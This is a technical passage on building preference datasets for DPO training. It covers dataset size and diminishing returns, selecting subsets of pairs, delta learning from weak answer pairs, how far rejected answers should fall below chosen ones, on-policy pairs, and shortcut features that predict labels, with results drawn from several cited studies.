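A small dataset contains accidental patterns. Suppose that ending an answer with a question makes it neither better nor worse, and that in each of 100 pairs, only one answer ends this way. Chance could easily produce a 55 to 45 split in favour of the question, which is only one standard deviation from even. DPO would still train the model to prefer the question. If nothing else distinguished the answers, the loss would be lowest at a relative gain of ln(0.55/0.45)/β for the question, or 2 nats with β at 0.1. With 10,000 such pairs, a one-standard-deviation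 split is 50.5 to 49.5, and the gain is only 0.2 nats.

New pairs can also cover prompts that the dataset lacks. A bound from Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, separates this benefit from the reduction in noise. They study models that have to follow many different preferences, such as seeking or avoiding risk:

worst expected loss ≤ worst measured loss + L · ε + √(ln(2M/δ) / 2n)

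M is the number of preferences in the data, and n is the number of samples for each. ε is the largest distance from any preference the model may face to the nearest one in the data, and L is how fast the loss can change with that distance. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ for losses between 0 and 1. With ten preferences and δ at 0.05, the last term is 0.055 for 1,000 samples per preference and 0.027 for 4,000. Adding samples of the same kind doesn't change L · ε, which only data of a new kind can reduce. The bound applies only to a model fixed before sampling, so it illustrates the two kinds of error but can't predict the result of a training run.

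More data of the same kind doesn't correct a bias that runs through the whole dataset. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on each of 14 preference datasets separately. Two of the datasets came from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare the answers of different models. The model's safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3 when trained on the 2023 dataset (20,465 pairs), and to 58.1 when trained on the 2024 dataset (34,269 pairs). Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers generally preferred more toxic answers. The two datasets are separate collections that differ in more than size, but the larger one clearly did not prevent the drop in safety.

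### Why each further pair adds less

In simple statistical problems, estimation error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent observations. A rough model of the error on held-out pairs is therefore a + b/√n, where n is the number of training pairs, a is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and b is a constant.

Suppose a model ranks 30% of held-out pairs wrongly after training on 500 pairs, and 26% after training on 2,000. The formula then gives a floor of 22% and predicts an error of 24% with 8,000 pairs and 23% with 32,000. Each fourfold increase in data halves the distance to the floor. The floor includes errors caused by wrong labels and by pairs too close to rank reliably, so more pairs from the same source won't lower it. A bias shared by the training and held-out pairs doesn't show up in this error, because rankings that follow the bias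 are counted as correct.

Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on multiple-choice questions about conflicting values improved little beyond 1,000 training examples. They used supervised training rather than DPO, on answers that expressed opposite preferences, and the task was narrow, so the figure of 1,000 may not apply elsewhere.

The DPO gradient is another reason for diminishing returns. It gives a pair less weight as the pair's margin grows, so new pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect. Training then depends more on the pairs that the model still ranks wrongly, some of which are informative hard cases and others labelling errors.

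This doesn't apply to a run that has barely started to learn. At an average margin of 0.2, a new pair still has about 90% of the weight it would have had at the start of training. Extra pairs would help such a run largely by adding steps, which the developer could also get by repeating the existing pairs.

### How scores changed with dataset size

The Olmo team varied the number of pairs from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B while developing its instruction-following model. According to *Olmo 3*, scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then stalled or fell. Scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, were still rising when the other two began to drop. The team saw similar trends in early experiments with pairs that GPT models had judged.

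Answer length may explain part of the difference. Longer answers tend to score better on AIME, and the chosen answers in the unfiltered pairs tended to be longer than the rejected ones. The model may therefore have kept improving on AIME partly because it was learning to write longer answers.

Hugging Face tested a wider range for SmolLM3, from 2,000 to 340,000 pairs, using APO-zero instead of ordinary DPO. Performance was broadly stable across that range. Extended reasoning got worse beyond 100,000 pairs, though less than it did at high learning rates. The final run used 169,000 pairs, but training on smaller datasets also improved on the SFT model, so Hugging Face plans to test ideas on small datasets first.

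Neither sweep separates the effect of more pairs from the effect of more training steps. In a single epoch at a fixed batch size, doubling the number of pairs also doubles the number of steps. With Olmo's batch size of 128, the peak at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs corresponds to about 590 to 780 steps. Scores may have fallen after that because further steps moved the model too far. If so, a lower learning rate would let it use more pairs. Hugging Face doesn't give the number of epochs for its sweep, but if each run made one pass at a fixed batch size, the largest run took 170 times as many steps as the smallest.

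The Olmo team interpreted its results in terms of total optimisation and swept dataset size together with learning rate. The settings it chose show that readers can infer little about total optimisation from the number of pairs alone. All three runs below used one epoch, a batch size of 128 and length-normalised DPO with β at 5.

| Model | Pairs | Peak learning rate | Steps | Learning-rate budget |
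|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 150,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1,172 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 200,000 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1,563 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 260,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,031 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |

The 7B Instruct run had 1.7 times as many pairs as the 7B Think run but about 22 times the budget. It also used far more than 100,000 pairs, although its final data mixture differed from the sweep's. A developer should not treat 100,000 pairs as a general ceiling.

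Only runs with equal numbers of steps can separate the effect of the information in added pairs from the effect of more optimisation. Feng and Yang compared 283,000 examples with 28,300 at equal step counts and got better results with the larger dataset, but they tested SFT rather than preference training.

Ivison and colleagues usefully compare dataset sizes within individual sources, though the comparison has the same confound. They trained on several large datasets in full and again on random samples of 60,908 pairs, the size of their UltraFeedback dataset. The SFT model averaged 56.8 before DPO.

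| Source | Pairs in full dataset | Average score, full dataset | Average score, 60,908 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 500,000 | 57.8 | 56.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 58.1 | 57.8 |
| Nectar | 180,099 | 59.2 | 58.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 61.0 | 61.0 |

Using the full dataset instead of a sample raised the average score by 0.3 to 1.1 points. At 60,908 pairs, the choice of source changed the average by up to 4.3 points. Some scores fell although the average rose. With all 500,000 StackExchange pairs, truthfulness was 11.2 points higher than with the sample, but coding was 2.8 points lower and instruction-following 2.1 points lower.

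Size also predicted performance poorly across the other datasets. HelpSteer, with 9,270 pairs, gave an average score of 58.0, nearly the same as HH-RLHF, which has 17 times as many pairs. A dataset of 500,000 pairs built from votes on Reddit posts gave only 56.9.

### New prompts or more pairs per prompt

A developer can enlarge a preference dataset by collecting new prompts or by making more pairs from existing prompts. Tülu 3 (2024) compared the two and found that new prompts improved the model, while additional pairs from the same UltraFeedback prompts helped little.

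UltraFeedback has four answers to each prompt, which can form six pairs, so the whole dataset can yield about 384,000 pairs. But if the labels come from one score per answer, four scores determine all six labels. The extra pairs then add no new judgements, and one mistaken score can affect three pairs.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives a sense of the loss. If each prompt contributes k pairs and the information in any two of them has correlation ρ, then n pairs are worth about

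n / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. With six pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the 384,000 pairs are worth about 110,000. With a correlation of 0.8, they are worth about 77,000, not much more than one pair per prompt. Nobody knows the correlation in advance, but it should be high when the same chosen answer appears in several pairs.

Later evidence is thin. Feng and Yang's experiment with sonnets points the same way, but it was too small to settle the question.

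Adding new prompts from a subject area does not always improve results in that area. In experiments for *Olmo 3*, the team kept the dataset at 100,000 pairs but drew half of them from a single subject area, so differences in the number of training steps did not affect the comparison. Drawing more pairs from coding prompts lowered scores on coding benchmarks. The team's explanation is that a prompt's subject need not match what differs between its two answers. For example, two answers to a coding prompt may differ in correctness, or mainly in how much they explain.

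A developer should inspect a sample of new pairs before generating thousands to broaden coverage. The prompts should cover situations where the model lacks the target behaviour, and the two answers in each pair should differ in that behaviour.

### Training on a selected subset

If many pairs in a large dataset teach the same thing, training on a subset should work as well as training on all of them. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decomposing the Delta* with 16,500 mathematics problems. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen solutions, and a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. An AI judge rated every solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including whether each step followed from the previous one. For each quality, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the pairs with the largest difference in rating.

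Training on the full dataset gave 60% accuracy on hard mathematics. Each subset of 5,000 pairs came within 0.65 points of that, and some subsets beat the full dataset on some tests. With only 1,000 pairs, accuracy on hard mathematics rose by up to 2.3 points over the starting model. Gains on science and other technical questions were up to 0.8 points. Selecting pairs by the coherence of the steps worked most consistently.

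Lee and colleagues trained each model until its loss converged and kept the best checkpoint before that point, so the number of pairs did not fix the number of steps. This makes their comparison cleaner than the size sweeps. But they report no results for a random subset of 5,000 pairs, so their finding may show only that 5,000 pairs were enough. Selecting the pairs also took 165,000 judgements (five ratings for each of 33,000 solutions), and the developer still has to generate all 16,500 pairs.

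Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, included random subsets. They computed reward margins with an 8-billion-parameter model already trained with DPO, and kept the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins. They then trained a different model, the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, on those pairs. Before DPO, that model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 2.6%.

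| Dataset | Total pairs | All pairs | Random 10% | Selected 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 385,000 | 17.8% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Skywork | 77,000 | 18.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 100,000 | 18.7% | 18.6% | 19.9% |

Training on about 6,100 random UltraFeedback pairs produced 94% of the gain from training on all 61,000, and a random tenth of Skywork beat the full dataset. But AlpacaEval 2 has only 805 prompts, so a win rate of 18% has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points, and most of the differences within a row could be noise. AlpacaEval 2 was also the only test of the DPO models, so the results don't show whether the small datasets preserved other abilities.

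Qi and colleagues also trained separate reward models on the same subsets, and on all four datasets the selected pairs gave lower reasoning accuracy than the full data. With Skywork, reasoning accuracy fell from 83.5% with all the data to 61.4% with the selected tenth and 63.4% with a random tenth. With RLHFlow, it was 77.2% with all the data, 75.6% with the random tenth and 69.9% with the selected tenth. Qi and colleagues also overstate how often selection beat full-data training. Their headline figure is more than 67.5% of cases, but their published scores give 11 cases out of 20, or 55%.

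Qi and colleagues justify the method by arguing that pairs with small margins have larger gradients, but they measure the margin in a different model from the one they train. In the new model, every pair starts with a margin of zero and the same weight, so the argument applies only later in training, and only if the same pairs are difficult for both models. The method also selects the pairs with the most negative margins first, and labelling errors are likely to be common among them. This may be why, in a further test with SHP, the reward model's overall accuracy fell from 70.6% with 10% of the pairs to 62.8% with 5%, which was still about 19,000 pairs.

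In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that a pair's value is not fixed. They estimate a pair's influence as the dot product of its gradient and the average gradient on a validation set. High influence means a training step on the pair should also reduce the validation loss. They split 5,000 pairs into thirds by influence and continued DPO training on each third, using models of 0.6 and 1 billion parameters.

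Training on the middle third worked best. The lowest third made the models worse at ranking unseen pairs. The highest third widened the average margin, but the loss on unseen pairs eventually rose because the models became very confident about some pairs while getting worse on many others.

Computing these influences took about ten hours for the 1-billion-parameter model, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with two measures that took about five minutes. The measures are the pair's reward margin and the difference between its loss under the current model and under a copy trained on validation data. Their method keeps pairs in the middle range on both. On UltraFeedback, it kept 64% of the training pairs for the two 8-billion-parameter models below. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against the SFT model on AlpacaEval.

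| Training pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4% | 63.9% |
| Random 64% | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| Selected 64% | 87.1% | 71.5% |
| Only the discarded pairs | 61.2% | 58.3% |

Selection made a larger difference here than in the experiments by Qi and colleagues, and the random subset shows that using less data does not fully explain that difference. The discarded pairs were weaker but still useful, since models trained on them beat the SFT model. All the benchmarks were open-ended chat tests scored by an AI judge, so the effect on mathematics, coding and factual accuracy is unknown.

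Zhang and colleagues found that different models led to different selections, with more overlap within a model family. Qi and colleagues concluded that difficulty rankings are consistent across models, because three selectors produced reward models with similar accuracy. But the selectors could have chosen different pairs and still produced similar accuracy, especially when many subsets work about equally well. Zhang and colleagues' direct comparison of selections is better evidence, and it supports scoring pairs with the model the developer intends to train.

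Lee and colleagues select the pairs with the largest differences in judged quality, Qi and colleagues those with the smallest reward margins, and Zhang and colleagues those in the middle range. All three studies report results close to or better than those from the full dataset, which suggests that large preference datasets contain many redundant pairs. The studies don't establish one best way to choose pairs.

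These methods are also less useful for a developer with only 2,000 pairs. Keeping 10% would leave 200, far fewer than any subset these studies tested. It makes more sense to read all 2,000 pairs and remove those with wrong labels or no relevant difference. Ranking pairs also can't remove an accidental difference that all of them contain.

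## Making each pair carry more of the intended preference

A large dataset can still provide little to train on if the two answers in most pairs are about equally good. Suppose the aim is to teach accurate figures, and the chosen answer is more accurate in 60% of pairs and less accurate in the other 40%. If the answers differ in nothing else, the DPO loss is lowest when the accurate answer's relative gain is ln(0.6/0.4)/β, or about 4 nats with β at 0.1. Doubling the dataset would not change this optimum, but raising the share of pairs in which the chosen answer is more accurate to 90% would move it to about 22 nats.

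### Better generators and no better model

The Olmo 3 team ran into this problem when it updated the preference data from its previous model, OLMo 2. It used newer models to write the answers and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers instead of GPT-4o. The model trained on the new pairs averaged 55.4 on nine benchmarks, compared with 55.5 for the model trained on the old ones.

| Preference data | Average of nine | AlpacaEval 2 | BigBench-Hard |
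|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 51.9 | 23.8 | 47.7 |
| OLMo 2's pairs | 55.5 | 35.2 | 55.6 |
| Newer generators and judge | 55.4 | 47.5 | 51.2 |
| As above, with weak models always among the generators | 56.3 | 44.4 | 50.4 |
| As above, with the worst answer always rejected | 57.4 | 47.0 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, without a judge | 57.6 | 46.1 | 49.5 |
| Judged pairs and Qwen3 pairs together | 60.4 | 49.8 | 66.9 |

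The team's explanation is that nearly all the newer generators were good, so the best and the lower-rated answers to a prompt no longer differed much. Training on these pairs still raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 12 points over the old data, but the other eight benchmarks fell by more than 1.5 points on average. The differences the judge could still detect seem to have been mostly in how appealing the answers were as chat responses.

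Two changes then raised the average by 2 points, both by making the rejected answers worse. Adding the Qwen3 pairs raised it another 3 points, mostly through gains on BigBench-Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. With BigBench-Hard excluded, the combined data averaged 59.5 and the Qwen3 pairs alone averaged 58.6, so the results support mixing the two sources, but less strongly than the 3-point gain suggests.

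### Learning from two weak answers

The Qwen3 pairs are based on what Geng and colleagues call the delta learning hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model can improve by learning the difference between two answers, even if neither is better than what it already writes and imitating the better one would make the model worse. Their experiment with section headers showed this for a trivial property. They also tested it on general ability, measured by the average of eight benchmarks.

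| Model and pairs | Before | SFT on chosen answers | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback answers from weaker models | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, the same pairs | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, its own answers over those of Llama 3.2 3B | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

The last row is the strictest test, because the model wrote every chosen answer itself. When Geng and colleagues reversed the labels, the average fell to 63.2, so the direction of the difference mattered. But where the chosen answers were clearly no better than the model's own, the gains were only 0.4 to 1.2 points.

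The gain was much larger in their main experiment, where the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B rose from an average of 57.2 to 63.4 across 11 benchmarks. The chosen answers came from Qwen 2.5 3B, which averaged 57.5 on the same tests and so looks no stronger than the model in training. But Qwen 2.5 3B was well ahead on mathematics (63.1 against 31.2 on MATH), truthfulness and AlpacaEval 2, and those three tests account for about two thirds of the total gain. Instruction-following is cleaner evidence because both Qwen models scored lower on IFEval (64.0 and 44.2) than the Tülu model, which still improved from 71.3 to 78.6 after training on their answers.

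The Olmo team found the same contrast when it trained on a stronger model's answers. On the team's reasoning benchmarks, Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2 and an early Olmo 3 model averaged 70.3. SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers lowered the Olmo model's average to 64.5, while DPO on the Qwen3 pairs raised it to 72.9. The team suspects that its earlier SFT data was better than the Qwen answers.

### Why the difference can point the right way

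Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. The task is to label random points x as 1 or 0 according to which side of a plane they fall on. A model is a direction θ, and its accuracy depends only on the cosine α of the angle between θ and the true direction. The student has cosine α₀. Two teachers, with cosines α_c and α_r, supply the chosen and rejected labels, respectively.

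The gradient of log p(y | x) is (y − σ(θ · x)) · x. Subtracting the rejected label's gradient from the chosen label's cancels the student's own prediction and leaves (y_c − y_r) · x. Averaged over all points, this is proportional to the difference between the teachers' directions, which has a component α_c − α_r along the true direction. That component is positive whenever the first teacher is the better one, however bad both are. The student improves at first if

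(α_c − α_r) · (1 − α₀²) > α₀ · n

where n is the overlap between the student's errors and the rest of the teachers' difference. With many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular and n is close to zero.

The proof leaves open how much the student can gain, which depends on how the teachers' errors are related. For example, a student with a cosine of 0.9 is 85.6% accurate, and teachers with cosines of 0.6 and 0.4 are 70.5% and 63.1% accurate. If all three make unrelated errors, the student gains less than 0.1 percentage points at best. If the teachers err in the same direction, most of their errors cancel in the subtraction, and the student can reach 88.7%. This is an argument for taking both answers from one model family. In both cases training must stop in time, because with unlimited training the student turns towards the teachers' difference and its accuracy falls to 55% in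 the first case and 83% in the second.

### How large the gap has to be

Geng and colleagues varied the quality gap by building 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated samples of each model's answers from 1 to 5. The trained model's average score rose as the rating gap widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The Tülu 3 preference data, which was built differently, fell on the same curve.

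Labels based on model size were good enough for preference training. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of them in the best dataset, and relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o lowered the average score from 63.4 to 62.9.

Training on two of the datasets made the model worse. In these datasets, the preferred answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32- and 14-billion-parameter models. The probability of both answers fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than what the model writes, because training then suppresses good text. If they are right, drawing pairs only from strong generators can make the model worse.

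In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found similar effects with Qwen3 8B. They trained a separate adapter on pairs from each of several small model families, such as Qwen3 4B preferred over Qwen3 1.7B. On knowledge and reasoning tests, the best single adapter gained 4.7 points, and merging three adapters gained 6.8. Training on all the pairs together did worse than training on the best single source, so adding another source of contrast, which helped Olmo 3, does not always help.

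Output format is worth checking after DPO training. In Sun and colleagues' experiments with search agents, DPO lowered the share of correctly formatted outputs from 97% to 83%, even though they had filtered the chosen answers for correct format. The share returned to 97% when they switched to ORPO, a preference method with a built-in SFT term.

### Correct and incorrect reasoning

In mathematics, the obvious way to create a gap is to pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. Lee and colleagues tested how much the correctness of the final answer contributes. They took a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model's solutions to 3,500 problems and built pairs in all four combinations of correct or incorrect chosen and rejected solutions. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on each combination. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model scored about 71.1% on mathematics.

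All four versions improved, to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Correct over incorrect was best and incorrect over incorrect was worst. Even training the model to prefer incorrect solutions to correct ones helped. On science and other technical questions, the order was slightly different:

| Chosen | Rejected | Science and technical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Incorrect | 57.26% |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 57.09% |
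| Correct | Correct | 56.72% |
| Incorrect | Correct | 56.63% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning, not in the final answer. But if preferring wrong solutions helps almost as much as preferring right ones, some of the gain may come from DPO training in general, whatever the labels. When Geng and colleagues reversed their labels, their model got worse, so the two studies disagree on this point. A run with random labels would have helped settle it. The differences of about half a point on technical questions may also be noise.

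Lee and colleagues' other experiments are closer to the original hypothesis. Pairs of solutions from a 7-billion- and a 3-billion-parameter model improved the Nemotron model about as much as verified pairs from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model. SFT on the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions made Nemotron worse. When the rejected solution always came from the 3-billion-parameter model, taking the chosen one from stronger models added little in mathematics but brought steady gains in science and coding. The gap between chosen and rejected solutions in an AI judge's ratings for coherence between steps was 0.96 points in the weakest pairing and 2.08 in the strongest. Lee and colleagues attribute the gains to the wider gap, but the chosen solutions were also getting better, and this design can't separate the two effects.

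### The case for better chosen answers

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They started from the same SFT version of Tülu 3 8B and used 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, each with five answers ranked by a reward model. In one set of runs, they always used the best answer as the chosen one and varied the rejected answer. In the other, they always used the worst answer as the rejected one and varied the chosen answer.

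| What varied | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected answer | 33.6–36.5 | 62.5–64.8 | 76.0–77.4 | 58.6–62.2 | 79.0–80.8 |
| Chosen answer | 25.8–36.5 | 61.4–64.8 | 75.8–77.4 | 56.1–62.2 | 78.6–80.4 |

Varying the chosen answer moved the AlpacaEval 2 score by almost 11 points, while varying the rejected answer moved it by 3. In a further test, improving both answers while keeping the average reward gap between them almost constant added 7 to 9 points. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen answers identical added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

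Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen answer's quality largely determines how well DPO works. Their results support this for AlpacaEval 2 and, less strongly, for truthfulness. On instruction-following and mathematics, changing the chosen answer and changing the rejected answer had about the same small effect. They also report no consistent trend as the rejected answer gets worse. That is true of a smaller dataset they tested, but with UltraFeedback, three of the five scores rose each time the rejected answer got worse.

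Their theoretical argument starts from a useful formula. If chosen answers come from a distribution π_c and rejected ones independently from π_r, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · (π_c(y | x) / π_r(y | x))^(1/β)

With β at 1 and rejected answers drawn from the reference model, this reduces to π_c, so the trained model would just reproduce the chosen answers. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can't be expected to get much better than its chosen answers.

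At ordinary values of β, the same formula gives the opposite result. Suppose a good habit appears in 50% of the model's answers, 30% of the chosen ones and 20% of the rejected ones, and the answers differ in nothing else. The odds of the habit are then 1.71 times as high in the chosen answers as in the rejected ones. With β at 1, the optimum has the habit in 63% of answers. With β at 0.1, the odds grow by 1.71¹⁰, or about 220 times, and the habit appears in more than 99%. The habit becomes more common even though the chosen answers show it less often than the model's original answers did, which is the situation that the delta learning hypothesis describes. The exponent amplifies accidental differences between chosen and rejected answers just as much.

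### How far the two findings can be reconciled

Both groups found that the two answers in a pair need to differ, but that widening an already clear gap helps little. Once the chosen answer was as good as the model's own, Geng and colleagues saw almost no benefit from improving it further, while Pan and colleagues saw a large one.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. AlpacaEval 2 dominates Pan and colleagues' results but is only one of 11 benchmarks in Geng and colleagues' average. Pan and colleagues also used a reward model to pick the chosen answers, and it may rate answers much as AlpacaEval 2's AI judge does. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because training on Geng and colleagues' weak pairs gave a score of 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 32.8 for the much better answers in the Tülu 3 data. Pan and colleagues' best dataset gave 36.5.

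The chosen answers still have to meet a minimum quality. Qwen 2.5 1.5B averages 45.8, far below the Tülu model's 57.2, and using it for the chosen answers gave a gain of 2.1 points instead of 6.2. That gain is smaller than the rating gap between the 1.5-billion-parameter and 0.5-billion-parameter models would suggest.

A developer whose pairs barely differ should therefore first widen the gap between chosen and rejected answers, and the easiest way is usually to find worse rejected answers. If the chosen answers are clearly worse than the model's own, they need replacing too. Improving the chosen answers further is most likely to help when the goal is open-ended quality of the kind a judge rates. To measure the gap, a reader or an AI judge can score both answers in about 200 pairs on the intended quality alone, without seeing which was chosen.

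### When the rejected answer is too bad

More contrast between the two answers in a pair does not always help. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) showed this with pairs sampled from the model being trained. The usual method draws about five answers per prompt, scores them with a reward model and pairs the best with the worst. When the researchers raised the number of samples to 200, results stopped improving and often got worse, although the reward gap kept growing.

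They then picked seven answers to each prompt by their position in the distribution of rewards: the highest, the lowest, the mean (μ), and the answers one and two standard deviations (σ) above and below the mean. Pairing these positions in every possible way gave 21 datasets, and they trained four models on each. The best results came from a chosen answer at the maximum or at μ + 2σ and a rejected answer at μ − 2σ. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the pair at μ + 2σ and μ − 2σ gave a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about 3 points above the usual method. The win rate was much lower, at 34.6%, when the rejected answer was at μ + σ, which made the gap too small.

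Training loss was again misleading, since it was lowest for the pairs of highest and lowest reward, which did not produce the best model. Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting. The worst of 200 answers may often be broken text or an answer the reward model scored wrongly, and a model can learn to tell such answers from the best ones without learning much about quality. These pairs also quickly lose weight in the DPO gradient because their margins grow fast.

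Their practical recipe uses the worst of five random samples as the rejected answer and the best of all samples as the chosen one. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, but if rewards are normally distributed, it lies on average only 1.2σ below the mean. The worst of 200 lies about 2.7σ below. The evidence therefore supports a fairly broad range for the rejected answer's reward rather than one exact value.

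With 400 samples per prompt, the recipe reached 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for the usual method. But earlier work reported 48.2% for DPO on the same model with only five samples, so the extra sampling may help very little.

The Olmo team's success with the worst answer is consistent with this. The team modelled its pipeline on UltraFeedback, which has four answers per prompt, and the worst of four is about one standard deviation below the mean. Those answers also came from more than one model. It is reasonable to use the worst of a few answers, but not the worst of hundreds.

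### Rejected answers that the model would write

A large gap between the chosen and rejected responses is useful only if it reflects a fault the model has. Suppose a model invents references in 20% of its answers. A much smaller model might also invent references, but write broken sentences and stray from the question as well. If its answers are used as the rejected responses, much of the training goes into avoiding faults the larger model never had.

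With on-policy pairs, DPO works on the model's own failure rate directly. Call P the probability that the model fails on a given prompt. If the rejected answers are random samples of its failures, then at the start of training

average of ∇log π(r | x) = ∇log P

The same holds for successes, with 1 − P in place of P. Every pair has the same weight at the first step, so that step moves the model in the direction that most increases the log-odds of success. No such identity holds for other models' answers, and the effect there depends on how far the update carries over. The equation also becomes less accurate as the stored answers become less on-policy.

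Selecting failures as the rejected answers is essential. Averaged over all the model's answers, ∇log π is zero, because the probabilities always add up to one. If a developer uses unselected samples as the rejected answers and another model's text as the chosen ones, the gradients from the rejected answers cancel out on average at first, and DPO acts much like SFT. Pan and colleagues confirmed this by generating new rejected answers throughout training. On AlpacaEval 2, the model scored 37.6 with DPO and 35.8 with SFT on the same chosen answers. Such pairs make sense only if the chosen answers are worth imitating, which rules out the weak chosen answers that can work in delta learning.

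Direct comparisons mostly favour on-policy data. *CroCo*, a 2026 study of preference training across languages, compared training EuroLLM-9B on pairs made from its own answers with training it on pairs from a 3-billion-parameter Aya model. The model's own pairs did better in 10 of 14 settings, while the Aya pairs improved scores by at most 1.7 points and often not at all. Poor data can't easily explain this, since the Aya model itself did well with pairs from its own answers. However, the Aya model is smaller and may have had more to learn from them.

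A small share of on-policy data may be enough. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, making 10% of the data on-policy raised AlpacaEval 2 from 34.5 to 39.4 and GSM8K from 80.8 to 82.2, although truthfulness fell by about 2 points. Using 20% did no better. When the chosen answers were poor, making 10% of the data on-policy raised AlpacaEval 2 by only 1.9 points.

Even training against the model's own wrong solutions can penalize sound reasoning. A long solution may contain nine sound steps and one bad one, and DPO lowers the probability of all ten. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) found that standard DPO with the model's own wrong solutions hardly improved as they added problems. They then cut each wrong solution at the first step from which the model could usually no longer reach the right result, and used that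 fragment as the rejected answer. This helped about as much as having eight times as much data for SFT. Finding that step requires many extra completions and a way to check the result.

On-policy pairs also require the model to succeed sometimes and fail sometimes. With eight samples per prompt and a success rate of 20%, about 83% of prompts yield at least one success and one failure, so the developer needs about 2,400 prompts to get 2,000 pairs. With a success rate of 2%, only 15% of prompts do, and the developer needs about 13,400. For rarer behaviours, the chosen answers have to come from another source, such as a stronger model's edits of the failures.

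Off-policy pairs can be enough when the aim is general ability and the rejected answers contain worse versions of the kinds of error the model makes. The Tülu and Olmo results above came from such pairs. One known weakness of off-policy pairs is that the generators' styles can also predict the label. Curci and colleagues found that pairs from two fixed generators did worse than judged answers from many models for this reason. Another is that the answers don't match the model's own text. A round of SFT can reduce this mismatch, and *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) suggests, as a hypothesis, using easy questions for that round.

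A developer can compare about 50 of the model's failures with 50 rejected answers to see whether they share the same faults. If they do, the developer can keep the off-policy pairs. If they don't, replacing the rejected answers with the model's own failures is likely to help more than adding more off-policy pairs. A developer who trains on off-policy and on-policy pairs in sequence should normally put the on-policy stage last because, as *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) points out, the reverse order ends on the mismatched data that on-policy sampling was meant to correct.

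## How a model learns the marks of synthetic rejected answers

Two models' answers always differ in more than quality. If one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, any habit that separates the two models also predicts the label. For example, the larger model might write longer answers or put its final result in a box. DPO can teach such a habit, called a shortcut, just as well as it teaches the intended preference.

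### How well a habit predicts the label

Curci and colleagues derive a formula for how much a habit gives away. Let p be the share of chosen answers with some feature, such as a bulleted list, and q the share of rejected answers with it. A classifier that checks only for this feature picks the answer that has it, and guesses when both or neither do. If the two models write their answers independently, there are three cases:

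- With probability p(1 − q), only the chosen answer has the feature, and the classifier is right.
- With probability q(1 − p), only the rejected answer has it, and the classifier is wrong.
- Otherwise both or neither have it, and the classifier is right half the time.

Its accuracy is therefore

p(1 − q) + ½ · [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + ½(p − q)

If the feature is more common in the rejected answers, the classifier does best by picking the answer without it, so its best accuracy in general is ½ + ½|p − q|. If 90% of chosen answers (p) and 30% of rejected answers (q) have the feature, the accuracy is 80%. Only the chosen answer has the feature in 63% of pairs, only the rejected answer has it in 3%, and the classifier guesses on the other 34%.

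The formula holds even if the two answers in a pair are not independent, for example when some prompts ask for a list and both models comply. The share of pairs where only the chosen answer has the feature, minus the share where only the rejected answer has it, always equals p − q.

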